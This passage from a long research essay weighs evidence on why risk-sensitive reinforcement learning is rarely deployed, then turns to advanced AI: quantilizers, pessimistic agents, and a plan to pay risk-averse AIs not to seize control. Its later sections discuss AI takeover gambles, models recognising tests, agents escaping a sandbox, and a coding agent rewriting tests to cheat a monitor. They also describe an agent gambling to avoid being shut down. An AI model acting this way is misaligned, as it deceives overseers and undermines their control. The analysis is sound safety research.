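If classical control is good enough, that mainly explains the first gap, because it is a reason to reject every learned controller. It may also affect the second gap by limiting which problems reinforcement learning is used for. If teams deploy reinforcement learning only where it performs far better than classical control, they will be working on problems where performance is the main difficulty, and they may add caution later through a margin or a shield.

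Linear-exponential-quadratic control is a risk-sensitive method that never became an industrial standard under its own name. Noisy estimates and faulty recursions cannot explain this, because the method has an exact solution and does not estimate a tail from rare episodes. Engineers' preference for familiar margins over a risk level could explain it. But the exact solution covers only linear systems with Gaussian noise, where the tails are mild and ordinary tuning can often produce a similar controller. Engineers have more reason to use a risk measure for a walking robot that can fall down a staircase than for these systems.

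## Evidence that separates the explanations

Risk-sensitive training may usually add little. Engineers would then have little reason to use it, and the second gap could be explained without any barrier. Most of the explanations above assume instead that a risk measure would make a system safer and that something keeps engineers from using one.

Policies A and B show how this could happen. If the penalty for the disaster is 100 points, a CVaR learner at α = 0.05 chooses B and a risk-neutral learner chooses A. If the penalty is 1,000, both choose B, so a team already using that penalty gains nothing from CVaR. A fair test therefore needs a risk-neutral baseline with a well-tuned penalty, and ideally a shield for both learners.

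### Pessimism that raised the average

Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, trained simulated robots on six tasks from OpenAI's Safety Gym, with five random seeds for each. A robot had 1,000 steps to reach targets, press buttons or push a box as many times as it could, and it lost a fixed amount of reward for each adverse event. The training program sorted each batch of 30 episodes by return and gave the worse ones more weight, according to the slope of

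$$w(p) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + 0.5\right)$$

where p is an episode's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. An episode at the 5th percentile gets about twice its normal weight, and one at the 95th gets about 0.4 times. This is much milder than CVaR at α = 0.05, which multiplies the worst episodes by twenty and discards the rest. It is still enough to reject policy A, whose 1 percent chance of disaster counts as 3.4 percent, for a score of about −7.

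The baseline used the same algorithm with equal weights. On three of the tasks, the trained agents scored as follows in testing:

| Task | Average return, equal weights | Average return, pessimistic weights | Pessimistic score, equal weights | Pessimistic score, pessimistic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach targets | 15.6 | 17.9 | 12.4 | 15.3 |
| Press buttons | 11.5 | 16.7 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| Push a box | 4.1 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 6.6 |

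The pessimistic agents also had a higher average return than the risk-neutral agent. The risk-neutral agent was trained to maximize average return, so it must have failed to find the best policy. Markowitz and colleagues think that focusing on bad episodes keeps an agent's actions varied for longer, so it explores more before settling on a policy. They doubt that this is the whole reason, because FOCOPS, another algorithm in their tests, kept its actions even more varied and earned less reward.

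They also ran a version in which the program adjusted the penalty during training until the average cost reached a target, set at half of what an agent unaware of penalties would incur. At equal average cost, the pessimistic agents earned more reward than every baseline on all six tasks. This is good evidence that the weighting helps, but the same argument applies here. The best risk-neutral policy would by definition earn the most average reward at that average cost, so the pessimistic agents' advantage came from learning better rather than from having a different objective.

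The method needed little extra tuning. One setting of the weights worked on five of the six tasks, and the sixth needed a milder one. Training took 13 to 16 percent longer than with PPO. An engineer could reasonably adopt the method just to get more reward.

*Optimal Transport-Guided Safety in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern on small test problems. Its risk-averse agent had 35 percent fewer failures in one scenario than SARSA, a basic learning algorithm, and earned a higher return.

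### What the Delft aircraft shows

In a flight-control study from Delft, the baseline included a distributional agent without a risk measure. Seres, Liu and van Kampen (2023), in *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, trained agents to control the pitch and roll of a simulated Cessna Citation II, ten agents of each kind:

| Agent | Average return | Standard deviation of return | Tracking error |
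|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic, risk-neutral | −149 | 177 | 12.5 |
| Distributional critic, risk-neutral | −122 | 32 | 12.4 |
| Distributional critic, risk-averse | −118 | 31 | 12.0 |

Nearly all of the 82 percent reduction in the spread of returns came from learning the distribution, and the risk measure added almost nothing. The differences in average return were not statistically significant. Without the middle row, the whole reduction would seem to come from risk aversion. Any comparison between an ordinary risk-neutral agent and a distributional risk-averse one fails to separate the two effects, and there are many such comparisons.

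The risk measure did matter in a harder test that involved a steep climb. After 60 seconds, the target pitch rose to 45 degrees, which the aircraft could not reach without stalling. The risk-neutral distributional agent kept deflecting the elevator, and the aircraft oscillated and lost altitude. The risk-averse one held a safe angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and kept climbing, but earned a lower return.

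Seres and colleagues show this with response curves for one maneuver and give no failure rate. Their reward penalized only tracking errors, so the risk-neutral agent received no penalty for stalling itself. A penalty for a high angle of attack, or a shield that capped it, might have had the same effect. Seres and colleagues would answer that the risk-averse agent found the safe behavior without such a rule, which is an advantage for hazards nobody has listed.

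### A robot that reached more goals

*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a simulated wheeled robot among ten obstacles and ten restricted areas. Over 100 test episodes, the robot reached 239 goals with no penalty for violations, 329 with a penalty on their average cost, and 448 with a penalty on their CVaR.

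According to the abstract, there were also fewer collisions, but the average violation cost was 0.05 for the CVaR version, 0.05 with no penalty and 0.06 with the penalty on the average, each with a spread of 0.01. So the robot got more done at about the same level of danger. The five random seeds varied the test episodes but not the training, so they don't show how much the result would change if the team retrained each version.

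There is a more basic problem with the training loss, which is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{QR}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[(\mathrm{CVaR}(C) - c_{\max})^2\right]_+$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, the first term is the error in its predictions, and C is a set of costs from stored experience. The stored costs do not depend on θ, so the CVaR term has zero gradient and, as written, cannot make the robot more cautious. The two risk levels in the study also gave identical results, including the number of goals, as expected if the penalty had no effect. The code may do something that the formula leaves out, but until someone checks it, the study is weak evidence for any conclusion.

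### Baselines with a tuned penalty or a shield

In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) compared seven methods under the same average-cost budget on five simulated tasks, with five seeds each, for a total of 175 runs. Three methods adjusted a penalty or constraint to keep the average cost within budget, and three modeled or reweighted the distribution of costs. The seventh, their own, trains five cost predictors and penalizes actions on which the predictors disagree. This penalty is a pessimistic margin like the one in the building chillers, and they say it is not an estimate of tail risk.

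The main result is that no rival had both a higher average return and a lower CVaR of cost than BCPPO on any task. This standard is easy to meet, since an overcautious method with the lowest CVaR and a poor return would also meet it. On one task, pushing a box, BCPPO at least matched every rival on both measures. The costs were also artificial, with a small cost for each action and a large one whenever the robot's readings crossed a threshold that has no common physical meaning across the tasks.

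*Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021) put a shield on every policy. The simulated car had to merge or cross at intersections where it couldn't see all the traffic. The shield assumed that a hidden vehicle was approaching at top speed just out of sight, and it allowed an action only if the car could still stop in time or clear the intersection. The policies earned 1 point for getting across and lost points whenever the shield intervened.

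No policy had a collision, so the risk measure could not reduce collisions. Its benefits were in speed and comfort. The distributional agent crossed 8 seconds faster on average than an ordinary risk-neutral one, and needed 83 percent fewer interventions than a hand-written policy that always took the fastest safe action. As in Delft, the 8-second gain may come more from the distributional critic than from caution. But operators could adjust the agent's caution while it was driving, and it still drove reliably when sensor noise was twice as high as in training.

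Cautious rules of thumb can also go wrong. *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026) compares a risk-averse policy, a risk-neutral policy and a conservative heuristic for a robot whose penalty for moving grows with its load. The risk-averse policy avoided long trips with a full load by unloading at the nearest point. In scenarios without a crash, the heuristic had worse tail outcomes than either of the other policies. Harm in this task accumulates over the episode, and such tasks offer the strongest case for the added effort of using a risk measure.

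None of these studies compares agents with and without a risk measure when both have the same kind of critic, a penalty tuned for safety, and a shield. A safety team would need that comparison before deciding that a risk measure adds something to its existing methods.

### Null results and friendly test problems

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) found no significant difference in mean or CVaR between risk-neutral and risk-sensitive agents that balanced a pole on a cart. A difference appeared when the pole's length was changed after training, because the risk-neutral agent's CVaR quickly got worse. This fits the link between risk aversion and robustness, and means that a test under training conditions can miss the benefit.

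In the driving and Asterix tests described earlier, risk-averse training made the CVaR worse. Several other results favor risk-averse training. *RAMAC* (2025) trains agents from recorded data on six tasks. The risk-neutral method that was often the strongest of its kind had a worse lower tail than the risk-averse method. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* reports that its risk-averse agents beat the risk-neutral policy on CVaR when α was small, by taking a longer route around craters.

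Many test problems in the literature offer a choice between a short dangerous path and a long safe one, and researchers often add this choice deliberately. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* modifies several test problems so that the risk-averse policy is easy to identify, and describes designing environments with practically relevant risk-averse objectives as a research problem in itself. Such modifications are sensible for checking whether an algorithm works, but they also mean that the published gains come disproportionately from problems with this kind of choice, and nobody knows how many real machines face it.

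Risk-sensitive training often helps in simulation, but some of the benefit comes from better learning or a better critic rather than from sensitivity to risk, and the benefit may shrink further once a shield is in place. Risk-sensitive training quite plausibly adds less than the papers suggest to a system that already has a penalty and a shield, and that may be enough for a busy team to leave it out. The general claim that it adds little is too strong.

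### Where approval isn't needed

If certification were decisive for the first gap, reinforcement learning should be common where no authority has to approve it. This is roughly true, since companies use it for legged robots, ride dispatch and stock replenishment, while civil aviation largely excludes it. But failures also do less harm in those unregulated fields, so operators' fear of accidents alone would produce the same pattern. Refineries and paper mills mostly stay with PID and model predictive control, even though they don't answer to aviation regulators.

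If certification explains the second gap, risk measures should be common in games, warehouses and research robots. Agents in games had the whole distribution of returns available and chose actions by its mean, but games are a poor test because losing one injures nobody. Warehouses are not much better, since a company can average the cost of late parcels over thousands of orders.

Research robots are a fairer test, because a fall can break expensive hardware and no authority has to approve the controller. A few laboratories have used CVaR on real robots, including the Go2 and the wheeled robot in an office, but the most mature legged controllers still mostly use plain PPO. There must therefore be a reason other than certification that risk measures are rare on these robots.

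### Where a rule sets the risk level

Banks offer a natural test of whether the choice of α is the obstacle. Under the Basel Committee's standard for market risk, a bank that uses its own models calculates capital from expected shortfall, the banking term for CVaR, at 97.5 percent. This corresponds to α = 0.025, which gives the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes forty times their normal weight. At that level, policy A scores −194. Because the standard sets the level, nobody at the bank has to justify it. A trading desk also has a financial reason to limit its expected shortfall if it needs more capital when the shortfall rises.

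Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning should therefore spread in trading before it spreads in robotics. Finance researchers train hedging agents on CVaR, but it is not publicly clear whether banks trade with such agents or what objectives they use. Rawat's trading example dates from 2006, well before the capital rule, so it is not evidence of the rule's effect. The rule governs capital for a portfolio and does not require a bank to train anything on expected shortfall.

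Even a clear success in banking would be hard to attribute to one cause, because banks have two advantages that robot designers lack. Trading losses are already measured in money, so a designer need not decide how many minutes of delay equal a crash. Simulated markets also take few resources to run, which would make tail estimates easier.

### Where tails are easy to compute

If noisy tail estimates were the main obstacle, risk measures should appear wherever accurate simulation takes little compute. The hedging research fits this prediction, but ACAS X does not, because its engineers did not need to learn from rare episodes and still minimized an expected cost. Linear-exponential-quadratic control has an exact solution, yet it also never became an industrial standard. Noise may deter some teams, but removing it has not been enough to bring risk measures into common use.

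The other explanations can also be tested. If simulator errors made cautious training pointless, cautious policies should lose their advantage on hardware, but Zeng and Dixit's robot kept some of its advantage on ramps and turf. If classical control is good enough, learned controllers should appear first where classical methods work poorly, as they have on legged robots. If shields replace risk measures, adding a risk measure to a shielded learner should not make it safer, and it did not in Kamran and colleagues' simulated intersections.

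| Explanation | First gap | Second gap |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Prediction mostly holds, though failures also cost less where no approval is needed | Fails for research robots; games and warehouses are poor tests |
| Shields | Fails, since shields are old and learned controllers are still rare | Holds for collisions in one simulated driving test |
| Unreliable tail estimates | Holds for failures too rare for anyone to test | Fails for ACAS X, fits hedging research |
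| No justified risk level | Makes no prediction | Untested, because banks' training objectives are not public |
| Simulator errors | Mixed, since legged robots succeed despite imperfect simulators | Fails in one small hardware test |
| Classical control is good enough | Holds for legged robots and process plants | Makes no clear prediction |
| Risk-sensitive training adds little | Makes no prediction | Mixed, with few well-matched comparisons |

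### Observations that would settle the disputes

No study above includes the experiment needed to resolve the dispute over whether risk measures add anything. A team would train four versions of the same distributional agent, with and without CVaR and with and without a shield, and tune the failure penalty separately for each with equal effort. If CVaR's advantage disappears once the penalty is tuned, CVaR adds little. If the advantage remains without the shield but disappears with it, shields explain why CVaR is rarely deployed. If the advantage remains in both cases, engineers are giving up safety by omitting CVaR, and one of the other barriers must explain why.

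Such an experiment has to be larger than usual. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 0.5 percent, a team needs about 4,700 test episodes for each version. Results also vary between training runs, so with five runs per version, the team can reliably detect only differences at least about twice as large as the spread between runs. The test conditions should also differ from training, or the team could repeat the null result from the cart and pole.

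Once aviation standards cover reinforcement learning, applications to certify learned controllers will provide evidence about certification. If manufacturers soon apply, the missing rules caused the first gap. If several years pass with few applications, the cause was more likely the difficulty of producing the evidence that the rules require. It may take longer than that to tell, because nobody had applied to certify the airliner version of ACAS X five years after its specification was finished. If applicants disclose the objectives they used, those would also provide evidence about the second gap.

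Solving a collision-avoidance model like the one behind ACAS X for CVaR would test whether poor tail estimates are the obstacle, because the solution would contain no sampling noise. The lookup table would have to be larger, since it would also need to account for the cost accumulated so far in each encounter. If pilots and analysts preferred the result, that would strengthen the case that estimation has been the problem. If they found that it alerted too often, better estimators would not help.

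Answering the question about risk levels would require either disclosure from banks or a regulator willing to fix α for one class of robot. Comparing that class with similar robots not covered by the rule, before and after it takes effect, would be more informative than comparing robots with banks.

The easiest evidence to collect would be a survey asking teams that have deployed learned controllers whether they ever tried a risk measure and, if so, why they dropped it. "We never considered it" would support habit as the explanation, "it made training unstable" would support estimation problems, and "the safety team wanted a cutoff instead" would support the use of shields. Companies that won't publish their objectives might still answer anonymously.

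## What the barriers mean for risk-averse objectives in advanced AI

Some AI safety researchers want to make advanced AI systems risk-averse, hoping that a cautious system would do less damage if its goals turned out to be wrong. The record in robotics is a reason to doubt these plans, but how strong a reason depends on which barriers they would face. The plans also differ considerably in what the system should be cautious about.

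### Pessimistic agents and quantilizers

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealized agent that keeps a large collection of world models and weights each by how well it has predicted events so far. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined weight reaches a chosen level, say 95 percent. It then picks the policy that does best under the worst of them:

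$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\nu}[Z \mid \pi]$$

Here 𝓜 is the set of models the agent kept. This is robust training, except that the agent builds the set of environments from its own data. Raising the level to 99 percent brings in less probable models and makes the agent more cautious. The agent can also hand the decision to a human mentor at any step.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even if nobody listed that event as dangerous. Suppose nobody has ever blacked out a whole city. For any model that fits the data, another fits equally well but predicts that all reward will stop permanently after a citywide blackout. If the event is simple enough to describe, the second model remains among those the agent considers, so the agent avoids causing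 a blackout. The same reasoning would stop it from being the first to cure a disease. The proof also requires the agent's collection of models to include a correct model of the world, and the agent would need far too much computation to run in practice.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is cautious because it imitates trusted behavior. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives her example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trades that people make, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, which is the same cap that CVaR puts on its adversary.

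If one human trade in a million would crash the market and q is 0.01, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's trades would cause a crash. Over a thousand trades, that small risk could add up to a nearly 10 percent chance of a crash.

### Language models trained on their worst outputs

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is a score that predicts which responses people prefer. The usual objective is the average score. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) instead uses CVaR, which concentrates training on the worst-scoring responses, and takes its gradual schedule from Greenberg and colleagues' CeSoR.

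Chaudhary and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two small models that were already old. One task was to finish a movie review on a positive note, and two were to finish hostile text without adding to the hostility. In one example, the start of a review scored −2.99 for sentiment, the ordinary model's continuation scored −1.50, and the risk-averse model's scored 0.69. After an insulting comment, the continuations scored −3.47 and 0.49. These examples were selected, but the researchers also report that the risk-averse model did better on average over all prompts, with the clearest gains on the most hostile ones. The better average suggests that part of the benefit came from better learning, as with Markowitz and colleagues' robots.

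The risk-averse model's continuation in the first example also contradicts the prompt. The review begins by calling the movie awful and its plot stupid, and the model goes on to call the acting fantastic and promise to watch the movie over and over. The result makes no sense as a review, but it scores well because the text is cheerful and the sentiment score doesn't measure coherence.

The later paper *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model for many risk levels and lets the user choose the level, α, when using it, much as Choi and colleagues did for their robot.

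### Paying an AI not to rebel

A more ambitious plan concerns systems whose goals their developers got wrong. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AIs so that each additional dollar or unit of computing power is worth less to them than the one before. If such an AI turned out to have harmful goals, people could pay it to cooperate, and it would prefer a likely modest payment to a gamble on seizing control. Their preferred utility function for wealth w is

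$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

An agent that maximizes the expected value of this function ranks gambles exactly as the entropic risk measure does, with α in place of β. So the plan for restraining advanced AI uses the criterion that Howard and Matheson brought to sequential decisions in 1972, applied to the AI's own resources instead of a designer's reward. (This α is not the α in CVaR. A larger value here means more caution.)

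With α = 0.1 and resources measured in arbitrary units, a sure payment of 20 has a utility of 1 − e⁻² = 0.865. A 10 percent chance of seizing 1,000, with nothing if the attempt fails, has an expected utility of 0.1. The agent takes the payment, although the gamble yields five times as many resources on average. If the chance of success rises to 90 percent, the gamble's expected utility rises to 0.9 and the agent takes it.

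Utility never exceeds 1, so even a prize of a trillion would change nothing. The agent takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 86.5 percent, so this kind of caution weakens as success becomes more likely. Raising the payment to 50 moves the threshold to 99.3 percent, but only if the agent is sure that people will pay. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance they will, no payment has an expected utility above 0.8. CVaR wouldn't avoid the problem, because at a risk level of 0.05 the agent refuses the gamble only until its chance of success passes about 95 percent.

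Thornley and MacAskill also consider an AI that trusts people less. It believes that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and that there is only a 51 percent chance that people will keep their promise. With α = 0.01 per dollar, an offer worth $394 in total, or about 10 cents a day, is enough for the AI to choose cooperation over rebellion. A risk-neutral AI with the same odds of success would require more than half the universe.

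The proposal acknowledges that the deal fails for an AI that is nearly certain to win. It answers that weaker AIs will come first, and that people could pay them to reveal harmful goals and help with safety research. A reader of the newsletter from Forethought, which published the proposal, objected that if weak AIs never rebel, there will be no warning shots, and the first rebellion will be one that nobody can stop. The reply there was that an AI that accepts payment for evidence of its own misalignment gives a similar warning without the damage. That works if the evidence is convincing, but a failed takeover would probably convince more people.

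### Can training produce the preference?

Developers can't let an AI practice on real gambles for the world's resources, so they would have to train it on small gambles and hope the caution carries over. In experiments with a benchmark built for this purpose, training on prizes of up to $100 raised one small model's cooperation rate at astronomical stakes from about 2 to about 70 percent. The model still rebelled far too often for anyone to rely on this training.

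In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a different method on the same benchmark. They wrote twelve versions of a "constitution", a short first-person description of an agent that is risk-averse about resources. A copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt acted as a teacher, and they trained the model until it behaved similarly without the prompt. The training situations were open-ended, and none used the benchmark's format of a menu with stated probabilities.

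Results differed by model family across four Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. The Gemma models picked up the character much more readily. But on tests that changed the form of the question, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely", the method outperformed the other methods only on Qwen. The best Qwen versions chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on the benchmark's own format. The 90 and 95 percent figures come from the best of twelve versions of each model, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

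The failures are at least as informative. When Dhoot and colleagues let models trained on menus choose freely how to divide a budget, the models often put all of it on the gamble. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question near the point of indifference. The training hardly changed general ability, but on all four models it had the unintended effect of increasing the stated preference for quick rewards over later ones.

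When the stakes are large, this preference makes an agent too cautious to run a company. In one benchmark question, an agent with $70,000 chooses between an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000, and it loses everything if the gamble fails. With α = 0.01, the correct answer is the gamble with the smaller prize. But the agent values even that gamble no more than having $197 in total for certain, so it would give up about $69,800 to avoid a bet that gains $14,280 on average.

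Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI should be risk-averse only about resources under its own control, so that it can still take sensible risks for an employer. In Dhoot and colleagues' tests, however, some of the Gemma models' caution spread to a user's money. This is scored as successful transfer on the benchmark, though an employer might not consider it a success.

### Reasoning models and risk-seeking rewards

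Some research on reasoning models is moving away from risk aversion. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard training objective as risk-neutral but points out that researchers often judge the results by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem on 5 percent of attempts. The first averages 50 percent and the second only 5, but with 100 attempts at each problem, the second solves about 99 percent of them and the first still solves half. *RSPO* proposes training directly on the best-of-k score, which makes the objective risk-seeking.

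*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a similar idea on five models and six benchmarks. Its risk-seeking method beat GRPO, a common training algorithm for reasoning models, on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With more than 256 attempts, ordinary training left several models worse than they were before training. The risk-seeking method generally avoided this, although two models still did no better than before training.

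Risk-seeking objectives for reasoning models exist and have a sensible motive, but neither paper is evidence that a leading developer uses one. They suit mathematics, where a checker can discard 99 wrong answers without harm, but not an agent with access to a bank account, because wrong transfers can't be discarded in the same way.

The finished models look more risk-neutral than risk-seeking. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and looked for the sure amount that each model found equally attractive. It was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as neutral given how they spaced the offers. Newer models more often just calculate the expected value. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the others, and Opus 5.5 went further and refused many of the choices. A developer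 who wants the caution that Thornley and MacAskill describe would therefore be working against the general trend, though that trend doesn't appear to be inevitable.

### Which barriers carry over

Reinforcement learning is already routine in training language models, so the first gap doesn't apply. It also doesn't have to displace classical control, because PID controllers can't write software. Only the second gap remains, which is that developers who already use reinforcement learning would have to make it risk-averse.

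Examples of rare failures are even scarcer for advanced AI. A robot's developer can crash it ten thousand times in simulation, but no developer has a single AI takeover to train on. The payment plan avoids this problem because it relies on the AI's own estimate of its chances rather than on a measured tail. However, it needs a preference learned on small gambles to hold for enormous ones. This is another form of the sim-to-real gap, with the added difficulty that a language model, unlike a four-legged robot, might recognize a test and behave better on it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognize that they are being tested.

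Shields are also much less effective for advanced AI. A car's shield can calculate a stopping distance, but no formula can tell whether an email will persuade an employee to hand over a password. Developers instead use sandboxes, which limit what a model can reach without having to predict the consequences of each action. But in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. If the shield is weak, caution within the system can contribute more than it does in a robot that has a shield. But the lack of an accurate world model also makes that caution harder to train.

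Choosing a risk level still requires judgment, although the payment plan leaves more room for error. If α is 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the necessary offer rises from $394 to $3.94 million, which might be affordable for a very capable system. Thornley and MacAskill also warn that an AI that is too risk-averse would prefer a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 percent chance of receiving $394. With those numbers, the AI prefers stealing once α exceeds about 0.07.

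Even their recommended example has a smaller safety margin than this suggests. At α = 0.01, the AI would steal if it could get $100 with the same certainty, because that is worth 0.63 and the promised payment only 0.50. Offering more money wouldn't prevent this, since a 51 percent chance of any sum is worth at most 0.51. People would have to convince the AI that they are more likely to pay, or make theft harder.

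In advanced AI, the safety case is a partial counterpart to certification. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent". On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process and that its new requirements were slowing releases.

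The obvious difference from aviation is that OpenAI's own managers decide whether the company can train a model. Under its guidelines, several senior managers review the case and each can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. By December, OpenAI was proposing that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed capability limit, but the proposal leaves enforcement open, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

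Unlike aviation's rules, these documents apply during training, so reviewers examine the objective too. A developer could argue for a risk-averse objective and get some credit for it. So far, though, the guidelines seem to favor more familiar tools. The Indian Express lists cleaner training data, penalties for exploiting the test environment, stronger sandboxes and live monitoring, but no risk measure. Engineers took a similar approach with the satellite, using a penalty in the reward and a separate cutoff.

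### When the harm scores well

CVaR measures risk using only the lowest returns. If the reward function omits a harm, outcomes that cause it may have some of the highest returns, in which case the measure would exclude them.

Suppose a coding agent scores 1 when its program passes the tests and 0 when it fails. Honest work passes 80 percent of the time. The agent can also cheat by rewriting the tests. It then scores −1 if a monitor catches it and 1 otherwise.

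| Behavior | Average score | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.80 | 0 |
| Cheating, never caught | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cheating, caught 2% of the time | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Cheating, caught 5% of the time | 0.90 | −1.00 |

If cheating is never caught, it attracts the CVaR learner more than the risk-neutral one, because honest work sometimes fails, cheating never does, and the CVaR learner gives more weight to low scores. A monitor can reverse this. The CVaR learner goes back to honest work once the chance of getting caught passes 2.5 percent, while the risk-neutral learner keeps cheating until that chance reaches 10 percent. So having a decent monitor matters more when the objective is risk-averse.

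Robots have this problem too, but it is often hidden because physical failures tend to lower the reward anyway. In the Delft study, the simulated Cessna's reward had no term for stalling, but a stalled aircraft tracks its target badly, so the stall still ended up in the lower tail of returns. Nothing comparable lowers the score of a program that has rewritten its own tests.

Quantilizers and pessimistic agents are better suited than risk-averse objectives to cases where the reward function fails to penalize harm. A quantilizer limits how often it takes a harmful action that people rarely take, even if that action has the highest score. A pessimistic agent avoids causing unprecedented events, whether or not the reward function accounts for them. However, a quantilizer needs trustworthy people to imitate, and the pessimistic agent can't be run in practice.

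### Cautious training and cautious systems

A model can train on a risk-averse objective without becoming risk-averse about the outcomes that matter in deployment. Chaudhary and colleagues' objective penalizes low scores on sentiment and toxicity. Training a model to avoid those scores gives no particular reason to expect that it will avoid losing money or turn down a gamble on seizing some. Engineers rarely have to worry about this with a walking robot, because staying upright is both what they train it to do and what they need it to do in use.

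The payment plan directly targets the right preference, but models may still learn a behavior narrower than that preference. The models that put their whole budget on the gamble had learned to be cautious only when choosing from a menu of options.

Circumstances can also change an agent's attitude to risk after training. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* studies agents that must stop when their resources run out, and finds that this constraint can make them more or less willing to gamble than the people they work for would like. Suppose an agent has 5 units and needs 10 tonight to keep running. A sure gain of 3 would leave it short, but a 20 percent chance of gaining 10 could keep it running, so an agent that wants to continue its work takes the gamble even though it is worth less on average. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next week may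 be in a similar position. A reliable promise of payment would give it something to lose, which is why Thornley and MacAskill want to make one.

### Is it worth trying anyway?

Risk aversion doesn't have to work every time to be useful. Thornley and MacAskill present it as an extra line of defense alongside monitoring and ordinary alignment training. If it prevented 70 percent of attempts to seize control and monitors independently caught 90 percent of the rest, 3 percent would get through. But the two defenses probably don't fail independently. An AI skilled enough to evade the monitors is also more likely to succeed in seizing control, which makes risk aversion less likely to deter it.

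Missing standards and a preference for familiar controllers partly explain the slow adoption of risk-sensitive reinforcement learning in robotics, so slow adoption is not conclusive evidence against the method. AI developers face neither obstacle. For example, Dhoot and colleagues trained each of their models for 500 steps without needing anyone's permission or putting an aircraft at risk.

Language models are also easier to test than robots. Mikaelson and colleagues offered a model each gamble at eleven prices, 50 times per price, and also tried dozens of rewordings. No laboratory could repeat a damaging fall with a physical robot that often. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) similarly reports stable, model-specific risk attitudes, which makes measuring them worthwhile.

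But these are mostly easy questions. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, and they point out that safety may depend on very small chances of extreme outcomes and that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent. Tests like these make it much easier to find out whether a model is cautious about $100, but they don't provide the millions of independent trials needed to support a claim about one-in-a-million failures, and they can't include a real opportunity to take over.

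The analogy with robotics is closest for Chaudhary and colleagues' method, which uses the same risk measure and kind of gradient as the robotics work and takes its training schedule from there. The robotics record is therefore a fair guide for this method, and it suggests that developers can expect some improvement on bad outcomes that appear in training, partly from better learning, but little protection against disasters that never appear in training.

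We can learn much less from the record about the payment plan. The plan is meant to work when a system's goals are not the ones its designer chose. None of the robot experiments tested that case, since a robot's risk measure ranks outcomes by a reward its designer chose. The absence of CVaR from cars and drones is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI would turn down a gamble for control. Experiments like Dhoot and colleagues' are more relevant, but the caution in those still depends on the model and on how the question is worded.
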